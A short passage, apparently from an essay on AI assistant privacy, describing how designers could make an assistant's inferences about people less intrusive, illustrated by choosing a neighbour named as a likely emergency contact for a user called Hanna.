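Designers can make inference less intrusive. An assistant could search only when it needs to make a decision, work on the user's own device, and store its answer without the scores of the people it rejected. It could look for evidence of a specific ability, such as holding a spare key, before estimating how two people feel about each other. Once it has identified the neighbour as a likely emergency contact, it could suggest that Hanna ask him. The conversation would take a few minutes, and he would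 know why he was being called if an emergency happened.
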